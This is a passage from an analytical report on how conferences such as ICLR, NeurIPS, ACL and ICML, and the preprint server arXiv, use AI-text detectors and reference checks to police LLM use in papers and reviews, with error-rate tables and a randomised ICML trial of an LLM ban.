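| Pangram | 97.0% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

If reviewers polished 45,000 reviews this carefully, Pangram would label about 1,400 of them as AI-generated. Saha and colleagues checked the wrongly flagged reviews by hand and confirmed that the LLM had added no technical content. The risk of a false flag also depended on the LLM, even for reviewers who followed the rule equally closely. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen 3.

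LogLikelihood and Binoculars almost never flagged a polished review in this part of the data, although Saha and colleagues write that all the detectors misclassify a non-trivial share of such reviews. But the two detectors also missed more than half of the generated reviews, and they caught none that had been through the humanizer. A conference using either one would accuse few innocent people but would catch only some of the reviewers who submitted generated reviews without trying to disguise them.

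Real reviewers probably polish their reviews less carefully than the researchers did. When the prompt included the paper, or didn't tell the LLM to preserve the content, the LLM often added new points. Pangram labelled about 20% of the reviews produced this way as AI-generated. A reviewer who followed ICML's recommended workflow in a single chat, with the paper attached, could have faced a risk of being flagged closer to 20% than to 3%.

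In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found even higher rates for the abstracts of published papers. They asked an LLM to improve the prose and make it sound more human, and required it to make at least one change. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, but none of the 2013–2015 originals. Simple grammar checking seems much less likely to be flagged. Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion from the writing tool Grammarly in 100 human reviews, and Pangram labelled 89 of the results human and 11 mixed.

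Detectors are better suited to enforcing a complete ban, under which any LLM involvement is a violation. Pangram labelled none of the untouched human reviews "AI" or "mixed", but it labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "human", so it would miss most people who broke a ban only by polishing. Counting "mixed" as a violation may also produce more false positives than these results suggest. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero both rarely labelled a human essay "AI", but that their false positive rates were much higher when "mixed" counted as AI use.

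It is unclear how well a ban could be enforced against reviewers who use humanizers. In Saha and colleagues' test, Pangram still labelled 92.8% of the humanized generated reviews as AI or mixed. Karr and colleagues used a humanizer from the same company on LLM-rewritten abstracts, and more than 96% got past Pangram. The two tests used different texts and software versions, and either difference could explain the gap.

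Duarte and colleagues' detector, Sem-Detect, analyzes both the content and the style of a review. Different LLMs tend to make similar points about a paper, while people raise more varied ones. Sem-Detect therefore splits a review into separate claims and compares them with the claims in several LLM-written reviews of the same paper. In tests, it misclassified fewer than 3.5% of LLM-polished reviews as LLM-generated. Duarte and colleagues conclude that effective detection and fairness to legitimate users "can coexist".

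Saha and colleagues found almost the same error rate for Pangram and concluded that the rules are unenforceable. The two groups mainly disagree about how many wrongful accusations are acceptable. At an error rate of 3.5%, a conference with 45,000 polished reviews would wrongly flag more than 1,500 of them as machine-written, which is far too many if a flag leads directly to a penalty. Duarte and colleagues advise treating their result as one signal among many.

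### How much of the 21% is left

Saha and colleagues also argue that Pangram's estimate for ICLR 2026 probably includes many reviews with substantial human input. Detection errors don't make such an estimate useless, because one can correct for them if their size is known. Suppose a detector catches a share *r* of the generated reviews and wrongly flags a share *e* of the others. If it flags a share *f* of all reviews, the true share of generated reviews is

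*p* = (*f* − *e*) ÷ (*r* − *e*)

For ICLR 2026, *f* is 21%. With Pangram's recall of 97% and an error rate of 3.1%, the true share would be about 19%. This assumes that reviewers had carefully polished all the other reviews, so careful polishing can explain only a small part of the 21%. Careless polishing could explain more. If reviewers had carelessly polished 40% of the other reviews and Pangram flagged a fifth of those, the average error rate would be 8% and the true share about 15%.

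Pangram labels more than nine in ten reviews that an LLM expanded from a reviewer's own points as AI-generated. Nobody knows how many ICLR reviews were written this way. The 21% figure is therefore closer to the share of reviews that an LLM drafted, whether or not a person supplied the opinions.

This might partly explain why another detector produced very different results. Duarte and colleagues ran both EditLens and Sem-Detect on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers.

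| Detector | Fully generated | Human, polished by an LLM | Human only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Sem-Detect compares the points a review makes, so it may classify a review expanded from human notes as polished, while EditLens classifies it as generated. Sem-Detect also misses about a third of the generated reviews from models it was not trained on, but correcting for this raises its estimate only to just under 8%.

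The two detectors give closer estimates of how many reviews involved an LLM at all, at 56% and 66%. Sem-Detect's 66% is probably too high, since it mislabelled 35% of purely human reviews as polished in tests. About half of ICLR's reviewers probably had some help from an LLM, but it is much less certain that a fifth of the reviews were entirely machine-written.

### Do LLM-assisted reviews favour LLM-assisted papers?

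Researchers can also use detectors to compare large groups of reviews, where mistakes about individual texts matter less. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and from ICML in 2025. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text an LLM had written, and counted a text as LLM-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%.

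At ICLR, where reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10, the average scores suggested that LLM-assisted reviewers were especially kind to LLM-assisted papers.

| Paper | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both LLM-assisted papers and other papers, but the advantage was 0.38 points larger for LLM-assisted papers. It was still 0.38 after adjusting for research area.

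They then compared reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had received at least one review of each kind. This removes differences in paper quality. The extra advantage for LLM-assisted papers fell to 0.10 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among accepted ICLR papers, the area-adjusted estimate was 0.13 points, which was also not significant.

Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the apparent favouritism towards LLM-assisted papers to LLM-assisted reviews being more lenient towards weak papers in general. They used one randomly chosen human review to judge each paper's quality and compared the remaining reviews. LLM-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones for papers that the chosen review had rated 3 or lower, but the gap disappeared for good papers. LLM-assisted papers benefited more often from this leniency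 because they made up 6.2% of the weakest group and only 2.2% of the strongest.

This explanation is plausible, but the data don't rule out a small preference for machine-written text. The researchers repeated the same-paper comparison at each level of quality with 29 to 173 LLM-assisted papers per group, too few to detect a modest effect. Looking only at accepted papers could also hide a preference, because papers need good scores to be accepted.

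Leniency towards weak papers would be a problem even without favouritism, since reviews are supposed to help the organisers reject such papers. Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, review papers without a human reviewer's influence. It gave almost every ICLR paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. Real LLM-assisted reviews distinguished better between good and bad papers, which suggests that many reviewers did not simply accept the LLM's score.

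### What ICLR did with its detectors

The day after Pangram published its audit, ICLR announced that it would use detectors to find suspicious reviews but would rely on area chairs to judge them. It asked authors who had received such a review to send the area chair evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Some of this evidence was easy to find. The blog post on the ICLR data describes a reviewer who complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because an LLM had failed to read the figures. Another reviewer had pasted in the LLM's introductory remarks along with the review.

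In its retrospective, ICLR said it ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs could take this into account when reporting low-quality reviews, much as they would if a review were suspiciously short. ICLR said it would remove from its reviewer pool people who repeatedly wrote low-quality reviews. It did not name the detectors or say how many people this affected.

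Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false accusations. If Pangram and GPTZero erred independently on polished reviews, both would flag only about 0.1% of them, or about 50 in 45,000. The same phrases may mislead both detectors, so the real figure is probably higher. Requiring agreement also lowers recall. Of 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero labelled 108 as human.

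ICLR's approach can tolerate these errors because a wrong flag mainly leads an area chair to take a second look at the review. This depends on area chairs having the time and willingness to do so. Some of them may be relying on LLMs too, since Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial LLM use in up to 49% of the meta-reviews at ICLR 2025.

A conference would need much stronger evidence than a classifier's flag to punish reviewers for using an LLM to draft a review rather than polish it. The distinction depends on who formed the opinions and wrote the first version, and a heavily polished human review can read exactly like one that an LLM drafted. ICLR requires original assessments and chat records for 2027, which give its organisers better evidence to examine.

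## Checking submitted papers for machine-written text and invented references

ICLR 2026 used detectors to alert its area chairs to suspicious reviews. The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track used a detector to reject papers. By early June 2026, they had rejected 178 of 969 submissions for breaking the rule that allowed AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes, and had demanded proof that another 123 followed it. Other conferences have rejected papers for citing publications that do not exist, which is easier to prove than prohibited AI use.

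### How the NeurIPS chairs scored the papers

The chairs used version 3.3.2 of Pangram, the detector used for the 21% estimate for ICLR's reviews. Pangram splits a paper into windows, passages of 250 to 350 words by default, and estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged.

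A paper could therefore score 100% even if an LLM wrote only part of it. A 6,000-word paper has about 20 default windows. If an LLM wrote half of each window, Pangram might flag all 20.

In the first run, 273 submissions, or 28.2%, scored 100%. NeurIPS reports that the chairs found this surprisingly high, since audits had put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1% and it had identified only about 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. For comparison, they ran Pangram on papers from other venues, using FAccT's 2022 papers as a control because they resemble position papers and came out before ChatGPT.

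| Papers | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

High scores became much more common in both NeurIPS tracks within a year, but position papers had far more of them than dataset papers. That difference is plausible because an LLM can write an entire argument from a short prompt, while a dataset paper has to describe work that somebody did.

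The chairs worried that the default windows were too coarse, because an author who let an LLM write two sentences in each window might get the same score as one who let it write everything. So they tried windows of about 100 and 50 words. Shorter windows locate AI-generated text more precisely, but they give the detector less text to judge, so it misses more. To measure how much it missed, the chairs had ChatGPT generate ten position papers and scored them with each window size.

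| Window size | Average score | Scored 50% or more | Scored 70% or more | Scored 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 100% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 91% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| About 50 words | 61.8% | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

They chose windows of about 100 words. The share of submissions scoring 90% or more then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, or from about 415 papers to about 123. The share scoring 50% or more fell only from 70.5% to 62.3%, so most of the papers that dropped below 90% still had at least half of their windows flagged. The change protected authors whose LLM use was scattered through the text, but three papers written entirely by ChatGPT would also have fallen short of the 90% threshold.

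### Testing what Pangram flags

The chairs then tested which uses of an LLM would lead to a flag. They picked ten FAccT 2022 papers similar to position papers, took a random 100-word passage from each, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 process the passages in twelve ways. Two of these were clearly allowed under the track's rule, four were borderline and four were clearly forbidden. The other two were diagnostic. In one, the chairs inserted typical chatbot remarks into human text. In the other, they cut off part of each passage and had the LLM complete it, varying the LLM's share of the text from 5% to 95%.

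Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses but none of the passages with permissible edits, even where the LLM had changed the wording considerably. It never flagged a passage in which the LLM had written 20% or less. The chairs concluded that papers with very high scores had not complied with the rule.

### Who lost a paper

The chairs combined the scores with what the authors had declared about their AI use and with their other submissions.

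| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author submitted several papers alone, at least one of them above 80%, or had another paper desk-rejected | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to just under 90% | None | Evidence required | 123 |

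Authors in the first three rows could not appeal under normal circumstances.

Suppose Maya and Jonas submit a 6,000-word paper, or 60 windows of 100 words. Pangram flags 50 of them, for a score of 83%. They have declared that an LLM polished their English, and neither has another paper in the track. The chairs ask them for evidence. If Jonas had also co-written a paper that the chairs rejected, they would reject his paper with Maya too, without giving her a chance to explain how the two of them wrote it.

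Farah's paper is the same length, but Pangram flags only 33 windows, for a score of 55%. She declared that she did not use AI, so the chairs reject her paper without an appeal. If she had declared using an LLM for copy-editing, the same score would have had no consequences.

The declaration therefore mattered a lot. With 100-word windows, about 605 submissions scored 50% or more, but the chairs rejected or required evidence for only 301. If they used these windows for their decisions, as their account implies, about 300 papers went on to review even though Pangram had flagged at least half of their text.

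About 123 papers scored 90% or more, but the first row has only 77. The chairs probably counted the other 46 or so in the second row, since those papers also met its conditions. The 123 papers whose authors had to provide evidence are a different group that happens to be the same size.

### The evidence authors had to provide

The 123 groups of authors had until June 15 to show that their AI use had complied with the rule. They had to give the chairs a link to an online copy of the paper with its version history and identify three versions: one from before they used AI, one from just after the AI's most substantial edits, and the one they submitted. They had to show that the AI had added no new substance between the first two versions, and use their own later edits to show that they had checked its work. The chairs would also consider equivalent evidence. Authors who did not want to appeal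 could withdraw.

Such a history can show where the ideas came from, which a detector cannot do. If Maya and Jonas had a complete draft in clumsy English and the LLM only smoothed the sentences, comparing the two versions would make this obvious. The history helps much less if someone wrote the paper without AI and got a high score by mistake, because there is no AI-edited version to compare with an earlier draft. That author could only show the draft growing gradually and hope the chairs accepted this as equivalent.

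Authors also did not know beforehand that they would need these records. The call for papers had asked only for a declaration, and the chairs called the audit trail "a new approach" when they announced the rejections. An author who kept a single file on a laptop and saved over each draft may have had nothing to send.

The chairs defended putting the burden of proof on authors by arguing that responsible and irresponsible users of AI often look the same from the outside. They thought the burden of telling them apart should fall on the authors who chose to use AI extensively, not on the volunteers who review the papers. Authors who want to use it that way can keep records, which the chairs expect conferences to require by default in future.

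This is a good argument for a rule that authors know about before they start writing. ICLR's 2027 requirement that reviewers submit their original assessments works on the same principle, and ICLR announced it in advance. The argument is less convincing when the organisers introduce the requirement after the deadline, and it does not justify denying the other 178 papers' authors the chance to produce the same evidence.

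The chairs do not appear to have published the results of the appeals, including how many authors sent evidence and how many papers they reinstated. Those numbers would be the best available test of the scores between 80% and 90%. If most authors who appealed had convincing histories, the 80% threshold was too low to justify rejecting the 79 papers in the second row before hearing from their authors.

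### Objections to the NeurIPS rejections

The validation samples were small. Pangram flagged none of ten lightly edited passages, but that result is consistent with it flagging as many as a quarter of such passages in general. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labelled about 20% of human reviews as AI-generated after careless polishing, and Karr and colleagues found much higher rates for rewritten abstracts. The FAccT control was larger, but finding no high scores among 159 papers is still consistent with a false positive rate of almost 2%, which would wrongly flag about 18 of the NeurIPS submissions.

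The chairs did not reject anyone over a single passage. For a paper of 60 windows to reach 90%, Pangram must flag at least 54 of them. If it flagged a quarter of lightly edited passages at random, a paper made up entirely of such passages would score about 25%. But the errors are probably not random. Pangram may flag many windows in the same paper if the author's style resembles an LLM's or the author uses the same polishing prompt throughout.

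Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) later provided better evidence on human-written text in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They gave the same version of Pangram 5,000 abstracts published in *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018, and it labelled one as AI-generated and the rest as human. The upper end of their 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is 0.11%, which would be about one wrongly flagged paper in the NeurIPS track. These were published abstracts from before ChatGPT, and people who read a lot of machine-written text may now write differently. Still, probably few of the 178 rejected papers were written without any AI.

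The more serious risk is to authors who used an LLM in a way the chairs considered borderline, such as translation or heavy line editing. The decision table made no exception for them. If Pangram flagged at least 90% of a translated paper's windows, the chairs would reject it without giving the author a chance to respond, even if the author had come up with every idea and written every sentence of the untranslated text.

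Another objection is that the chairs cited an author's other rejected papers as supporting evidence, even though those papers had usually been rejected because of the same detector, Pangram. If Pangram wrongly flags someone's natural style, it is likely to do so in all of that person's papers, so a second flag adds little evidence.

The declarations have the same problem, because a statement that the authors used no AI is suspicious only if Pangram is right. An author who truthfully declared no AI use would have their paper rejected at a score of 50%, while one who admitted using AI was safe below 80%. The table's thresholds were therefore strictest for the people a detector error would harm most. Fully human papers should rarely reach 50%, since none of the FAccT 2022 papers did. But partial scores, like the "mixed" labels in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, deserve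 more caution than very high ones.

If a rejected author ran the chairs' own papers through Pangram and some scored 60%, the chairs would be embarrassed, because either they had used LLMs for some of their writing or the detector had flagged text that people wrote. The scores would be weaker as an argument against the rejections, because under their table the chairs would reject a paper with that score only if its authors had not declared AI use. The rule also covered only submissions to this track, and researchers may reasonably use LLMs in papers for venues that allow it.

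Critics also object that a closed commercial product decided whether papers were rejected. Authors cannot inspect how Pangram reaches a score, and the company gains from every conference that adopts it. One commenter on a blog post about the case compared such services to a protection racket, because worried authors have a reason to pay for a check before they submit. The chairs did run their own tests instead of relying on the company's figures, and they arranged for Pangram not to keep any of the papers. Outsiders can also test a closed product, as Nakajima and Mizuno did. But Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, which makes it harder for a rejected author to check the original score.

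### Errors in the other direction

Detectors miss machine-written text much more often than they flag human text, and the miss rate depends on which LLM the author used. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 LLMs from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce *PNAS* abstracts to their key points and then expand those points into new text. The detector Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's versions as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model with freely available weights.

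Pangram's default window is about as long as an abstract. If Pangram missed four out of five windows in a paper written with Muse-Glimmer, the paper would score about 20% and fall below every threshold in the NeurIPS table. Muse-Glimmer came out after the NeurIPS decisions, but authors can use it for the next conference.

The researchers also trained their own detectors to test whether organisers could solve this by keeping a detector up to date. They set each one to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught more than 99% of the rewrites by the model just before Muse-Glimmer, but only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. Running 23 detectors side by side, one for each LLM, caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own mistakes. A single detector trained on all 23 LLMs wrongly flagged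 only 0.8%, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting a detector whenever a new LLM appears, on both the new LLM and older ones.

Even a perfect detector would leave open whether a flagged paper deserves rejection. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, divides authors into three types. Type A authors think and write for themselves, type B authors have AI do most of both, and type C authors have their own ideas but let AI write them up. A detector flags types B and C alike. If it makes almost no mistakes, the probability that a flagged paper comes from a type B author is

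P(B | flagged) ≈ *p*<sub>B</sub> ÷ (*p*<sub>B</sub> + *p*<sub>C</sub>)

where *p*<sub>B</sub> and *p*<sub>C</sub> are the shares of the two types among all authors. With 40% of authors in type B and 20% in type C, this is two thirds. If wrongly rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, organisers should reject flagged papers only when the probability exceeds two thirds, so this case is exactly on the boundary. If type C authors make up 25% instead, at the expense of type A, the probability falls to 62% and a flag alone no longer justifies rejection.

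Hullman stresses that these shares are guesses, but she doubts that discouraging people from writing with AI currently harms science as much as having to read all the questionable AI-generated papers. The NeurIPS chairs would also reject her premise that type C papers are acceptable, since their rule prohibited them. Her model is more relevant to conferences that allow LLM-written text and only want to keep out careless work. Those conferences need evidence that nobody checked the paper, which a detector of LLM-written text doesn't provide.

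### Why an invented reference is stronger evidence

An LLM asked for references can produce plausible ones for publications that don't exist, which researchers call hallucinated references. To find them, a program extracts the title, authors and identifiers from each entry in a reference list. One common identifier is the DOI, a permanent code that publishers assign to a paper. The program looks up the identifiers, searches bibliographic databases for the title, and then searches the web. A person checks any references the program couldn't find.

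A cited publication that cannot be found is stronger evidence than a detector score, because anyone can repeat the search and an author can refute the accusation by producing the publication. Organisers also do not need to establish whether an LLM was involved. When ACL rejected papers for invented references in 2026, it said the references broke its ethics policy whether a person or an LLM had made them up.

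A publication may exist even if a search fails to find it. ICLR's checking system produced many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a non-English title into English. Other works are missing from the databases or have a typo in their entry.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows that an automated check can flag real references as invented and miss invented ones. Its first version, from January 2026, reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of LLM research could not be traced. The second version, from November, corrected the figure to 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. The original program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined DOIs to the text that followed and made real identifiers look invented. Of the 939 citations it had classed as phantoms, İlter traced 731 to entries in the surveys' source files, and none of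 those was fabricated. Nine of the 13 fabricated references were in papers from which the program had failed to extract any citations.

Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites Self-Refine, a NeurIPS 2023 paper, with the correct arXiv number but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that only looks up the arXiv number would accept the reference. An automatic comparison of author names caught only two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

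### Slips and fabrications

People made mistakes in reference lists long before LLMs existed, so organisers need to separate ordinary slips from fabrications.

| Error in the reference | Classification |
|---|---|
| Wrong year or venue for a real paper | Slip |
| Real paper with a DOI that does not work | Slip |
| Real paper with some authors missing or added | Disputed |
| Title of one real paper with the authors and venue of another | Disputed |
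| Real title with entirely invented authors | Fabrication |
| No trace of the title, the authors' work or the publication | Fabrication |

*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, a widely reported list by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, includes the disputed cases. One listed reference cites a real paper but omits two of its authors, adds another and gives the wrong conference. İlter counts such changes as metadata errors if the real work is still identifiable. Another reference combines the title of one well-known paper with the authors, year and venue of a different one. An LLM may have made this error, or a person may have pasted half of one reference over another.

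Most of the list is harder to excuse. It includes papers credited to "John Doe and Jane Smith" and to "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several arXiv numbers that end in "XXXX". At least 13 of the 100 references come from a single paper.

### How many papers contain them

In December 2025, GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 300 of about 20,000 ICLR 2026 submissions and listed 50 that each had at least one invented reference. Some had average review scores of 8 out of 10 and would probably have been accepted. GPTZero used such investigations to promote its reference checker, so it benefits from alarming results. If the 300 papers were typical, more than 3,000 submissions would have had the problem, but GPTZero expected to find only hundreds, so the sample was probably not representative. ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions, about 4%, for all reasons combined, although some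 authors may have withdrawn their papers before the organisers reached them.

A month later, Shmatko and colleagues reported on 4,841 papers that NeurIPS 2025 had accepted. They list 100 invented references and give the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53, about 1.1% of the total. Fortune (2026) brought the finding to a wider audience and wrote of "hundreds" of such citations, as GPTZero did in its introduction. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analysed the same 100 cases, GPTZero's staff checked every flagged citation by hand. At least three reviewers had read each affected paper before it was accepted.

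*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) later found more invented references in accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer security conference USENIX Security. It counted only works that do not exist and author lists that are substantially wrong, ignoring differences in year, venue or spelling. Usually less than 1% of references failed this test, but a paper has many references, and about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contained at least two likely fabrications. Some award-winning papers also contained likely fabrications.

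This is roughly five times GPTZero's share of affected papers, even though GPTZero counted papers with even one invented reference. GPTZero published only cases it had confirmed, so its total is probably too low. Russinovich and colleagues call their cases "likely" fabrications, and İlter's correction is a reason for caution about large automated counts. But Russinovich and colleagues found that the rate had risen at several conferences since the release of ChatGPT, and errors in reading reference lists would not obviously produce such an increase on their own.

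*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from the language processing conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025, including workshops. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference. Most were from 2025, and half were from EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences.

| Papers checked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ICLR 2026 submissions | 50 papers with an invented reference | GPTZero |
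| 4,841 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers | 51 or 53 papers with an invented reference | Shmatko and colleagues |
| Accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers | About 5% with at least two likely fabrications | Russinovich and colleagues |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP papers, 2024–2025 | Nearly 300 with an invented reference | Sakai and colleagues |
| 50 arXiv surveys about LLMs | 4 papers, with 13 fabrications in total | İlter |

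### Penalties for invented references

ICLR 2026 checked submissions for invented references and machine-written text during review. A program extracted the references and searched for them, area chairs looked at the ones it flagged, and the program chairs then checked these again. At least three people examined each paper with flagged references. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication, but authors could appeal. It also ran an AI-text detector on all submissions and told area chairs which papers had a high proportion of machine-written text. Unlike the NeurIPS position paper track, it did not automatically reject papers based on a detector score.

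ACL 2026 ran its systematic check much later, and only on the final versions of accepted papers. Reviewers had already found some invented references, which led to desk rejections. The program chairs say they could use an automated system on the final versions because these no longer had to be anonymous. After people confirmed the results, ACL rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted. Its executive then required these papers to go through the normal resubmission process, so correcting the references was not enough to have them reinstated.

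By then, reviewers had put time into these papers and judged them good enough, and some authors had probably booked their travel. An earlier check would have avoided this and need not be expensive. Russinovich and colleagues spent about four cents per paper, which would come to around $800 for a conference the size of ICLR 2026. The human checks take far more work, as İlter had to review 326 references to find 13 fabrications.

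The preprint server arXiv punishes authors as well as rejecting their papers. In May 2026, arXiv's Thomas Dietterich announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked an LLM's output. His examples, reported by 404 Media, were invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to replace the sample data in a table with real results. He reasoned that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

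After the one-year ban, authors can ask arXiv to reinstate them. In many cases they must first submit work that has passed peer review elsewhere, and arXiv usually lifts this condition after three such papers, its scientific director Steinn Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026). arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands of people, it would leave the main penalty to the collaboration. Sigurðsson describes the ban as a way to enforce existing rules more consistently.

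Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts supported the ban but doubted arXiv could police it at scale. arXiv relies on a detection algorithm and on complaints from readers. Sigurðsson says that tools are available, but testing and installing them takes a lot of work, and they soon go out of date because LLMs change and users adapt.

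Researchers disagree about whether one invented reference should disqualify a paper. After invented references turned up in NeurIPS 2025 papers, they debated whether the conference should retract the affected papers or let the authors correct them. Hullman, in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, mocks the view that such references are "not necessarily a big deal". A false entry among 60 references does not make an experiment wrong, and authors can remove it in a minute. But an author who cites a nonexistent paper cannot have read it, and readers have to wonder what else the author failed to check.

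İlter's results suggest treating one fabrication differently from several. Eleven of the 13 fabricated references were in two papers, which also had more faulty references of other kinds than any other paper in the study. Several fabrications in one list are therefore good evidence that nobody checked it, and they justify rejection. A single chimeric reference may come from a co-author carelessly using a citation-formatting tool, so a conference could ask for an explanation and a correction before deciding. ICLR and arXiv can both act on a single case. That rule is simpler to apply and gives authors a strong reason to check every entry.

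## Testing whether a ban changes reviews: the ICML 2026 experiment

ICML 2026 ran a trial to learn whether banning LLMs changes reviews. Organisers can use hidden instructions and detectors to find people who break a ban, but not to measure its effect on reviews. The conference randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either its conservative policy, which banned LLMs, or its permissive policy, which allowed limited help from them. Kim and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the ban reduced LLM use, but scores and acceptance rates were almost the same under both policies. About half of the reviews under the ban still showed signs of an LLM, which limits the conclusions anyone can draw from the trial.

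Seven of the study's eleven authors, including all four program chairs, helped run the conference, so they were evaluating their own rules. But they had written both policies and had no obvious reason to favour either.

### Why the assignment had to be random

Most ICML reviewers under the permissive policy had asked for it, and everyone who asked for the conservative policy got it. Reviewers who want a ban may be more experienced, work in more mathematical fields or be harder to please. If they gave lower scores, anyone comparing the two groups might mistake a difference between reviewers for an effect of the ban. The papers may have differed too, since authors also chose whether to require the ban.

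Without random assignment, researchers have to find comparable cases afterwards. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) did this for ICLR 2024, which had 7,404 submissions. It paired papers with similar topics, reviews and scores, where only one paper in each pair had received an AI-assisted review. It estimated that such a review raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points on average, and by 4.9 points for borderline papers. But pairing accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. For example, reviewers who use LLMs may also be more reluctant to reject papers.

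Random assignment makes the groups alike in every respect except for chance differences, and statisticians can calculate how large those are likely to be.

ICML had warned reviewers in its policy that it might assign some of them at random. The chairs wanted to run an experiment and also to check whether reviewers under one policy gave systematically higher scores, in which case they would "act to compensate". They randomised only where people had left the choice open, so every paper whose authors had required a ban kept it.

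### Randomising papers and reviewers

The trial began with the 16,877 main-track papers whose authors allowed either policy. The organisers randomly switched 10% of them (1,686 papers) to the conservative policy, and all the reviewers of those papers had to follow the ban. The other 15,191 papers stayed under the permissive policy, but some of their reviewers were under the ban too. At 3.8 reviews each, these papers needed nearly 58,000 reviews. ICML received about 34,000 reviews from people under the permissive policy, all for these papers, so only about three in five of their reviews came from people allowed to use an LLM.

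This comparison shows what happens to a paper under a ban. It does not fully isolate the ban's effect on a reviewer, because the two groups of papers also had different kinds of reviewers. People who had asked to use LLMs could review the other papers but not the switched ones.

The organisers therefore randomised reviewers as well. To be eligible, reviewers had to accept either policy, and all their assigned papers had to allow the permissive one. The second condition excluded most reviewers, because only about 71% of papers allowed the permissive policy. A reviewer with five randomly chosen papers would meet the condition only about 18% of the time. The organisers assigned 1,008 eligible reviewers to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. Kim and colleagues warn that these reviewers may differ from others in field and seniority.

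They then looked only at the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each of these groups. Suppose Ines and Bram both accept either policy and are reviewing the same paper. ICML randomly gives Ines the conservative policy and Bram the permissive one. If Bram gives a higher score, a difference between papers can't be the reason. He may just be more generous than Ines, but over 940 papers such personal differences should roughly cancel out.

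### Scores, decisions and length

Kim and colleagues compared the reviews' scores, the reviewers' confidence in their assessments, the length of the reviews and their quality, which area chairs rated from 0 to 6. Because some area chairs are more generous than others, the researchers converted each rating to how many standard deviations it was above or below that area chair's average. For the switched papers, they also compared final decisions.

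The table shows the result under the permissive policy minus the result under the conservative one, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals in the middle column for acceptance, score and confidence are calculated from the study's group sizes and spreads.

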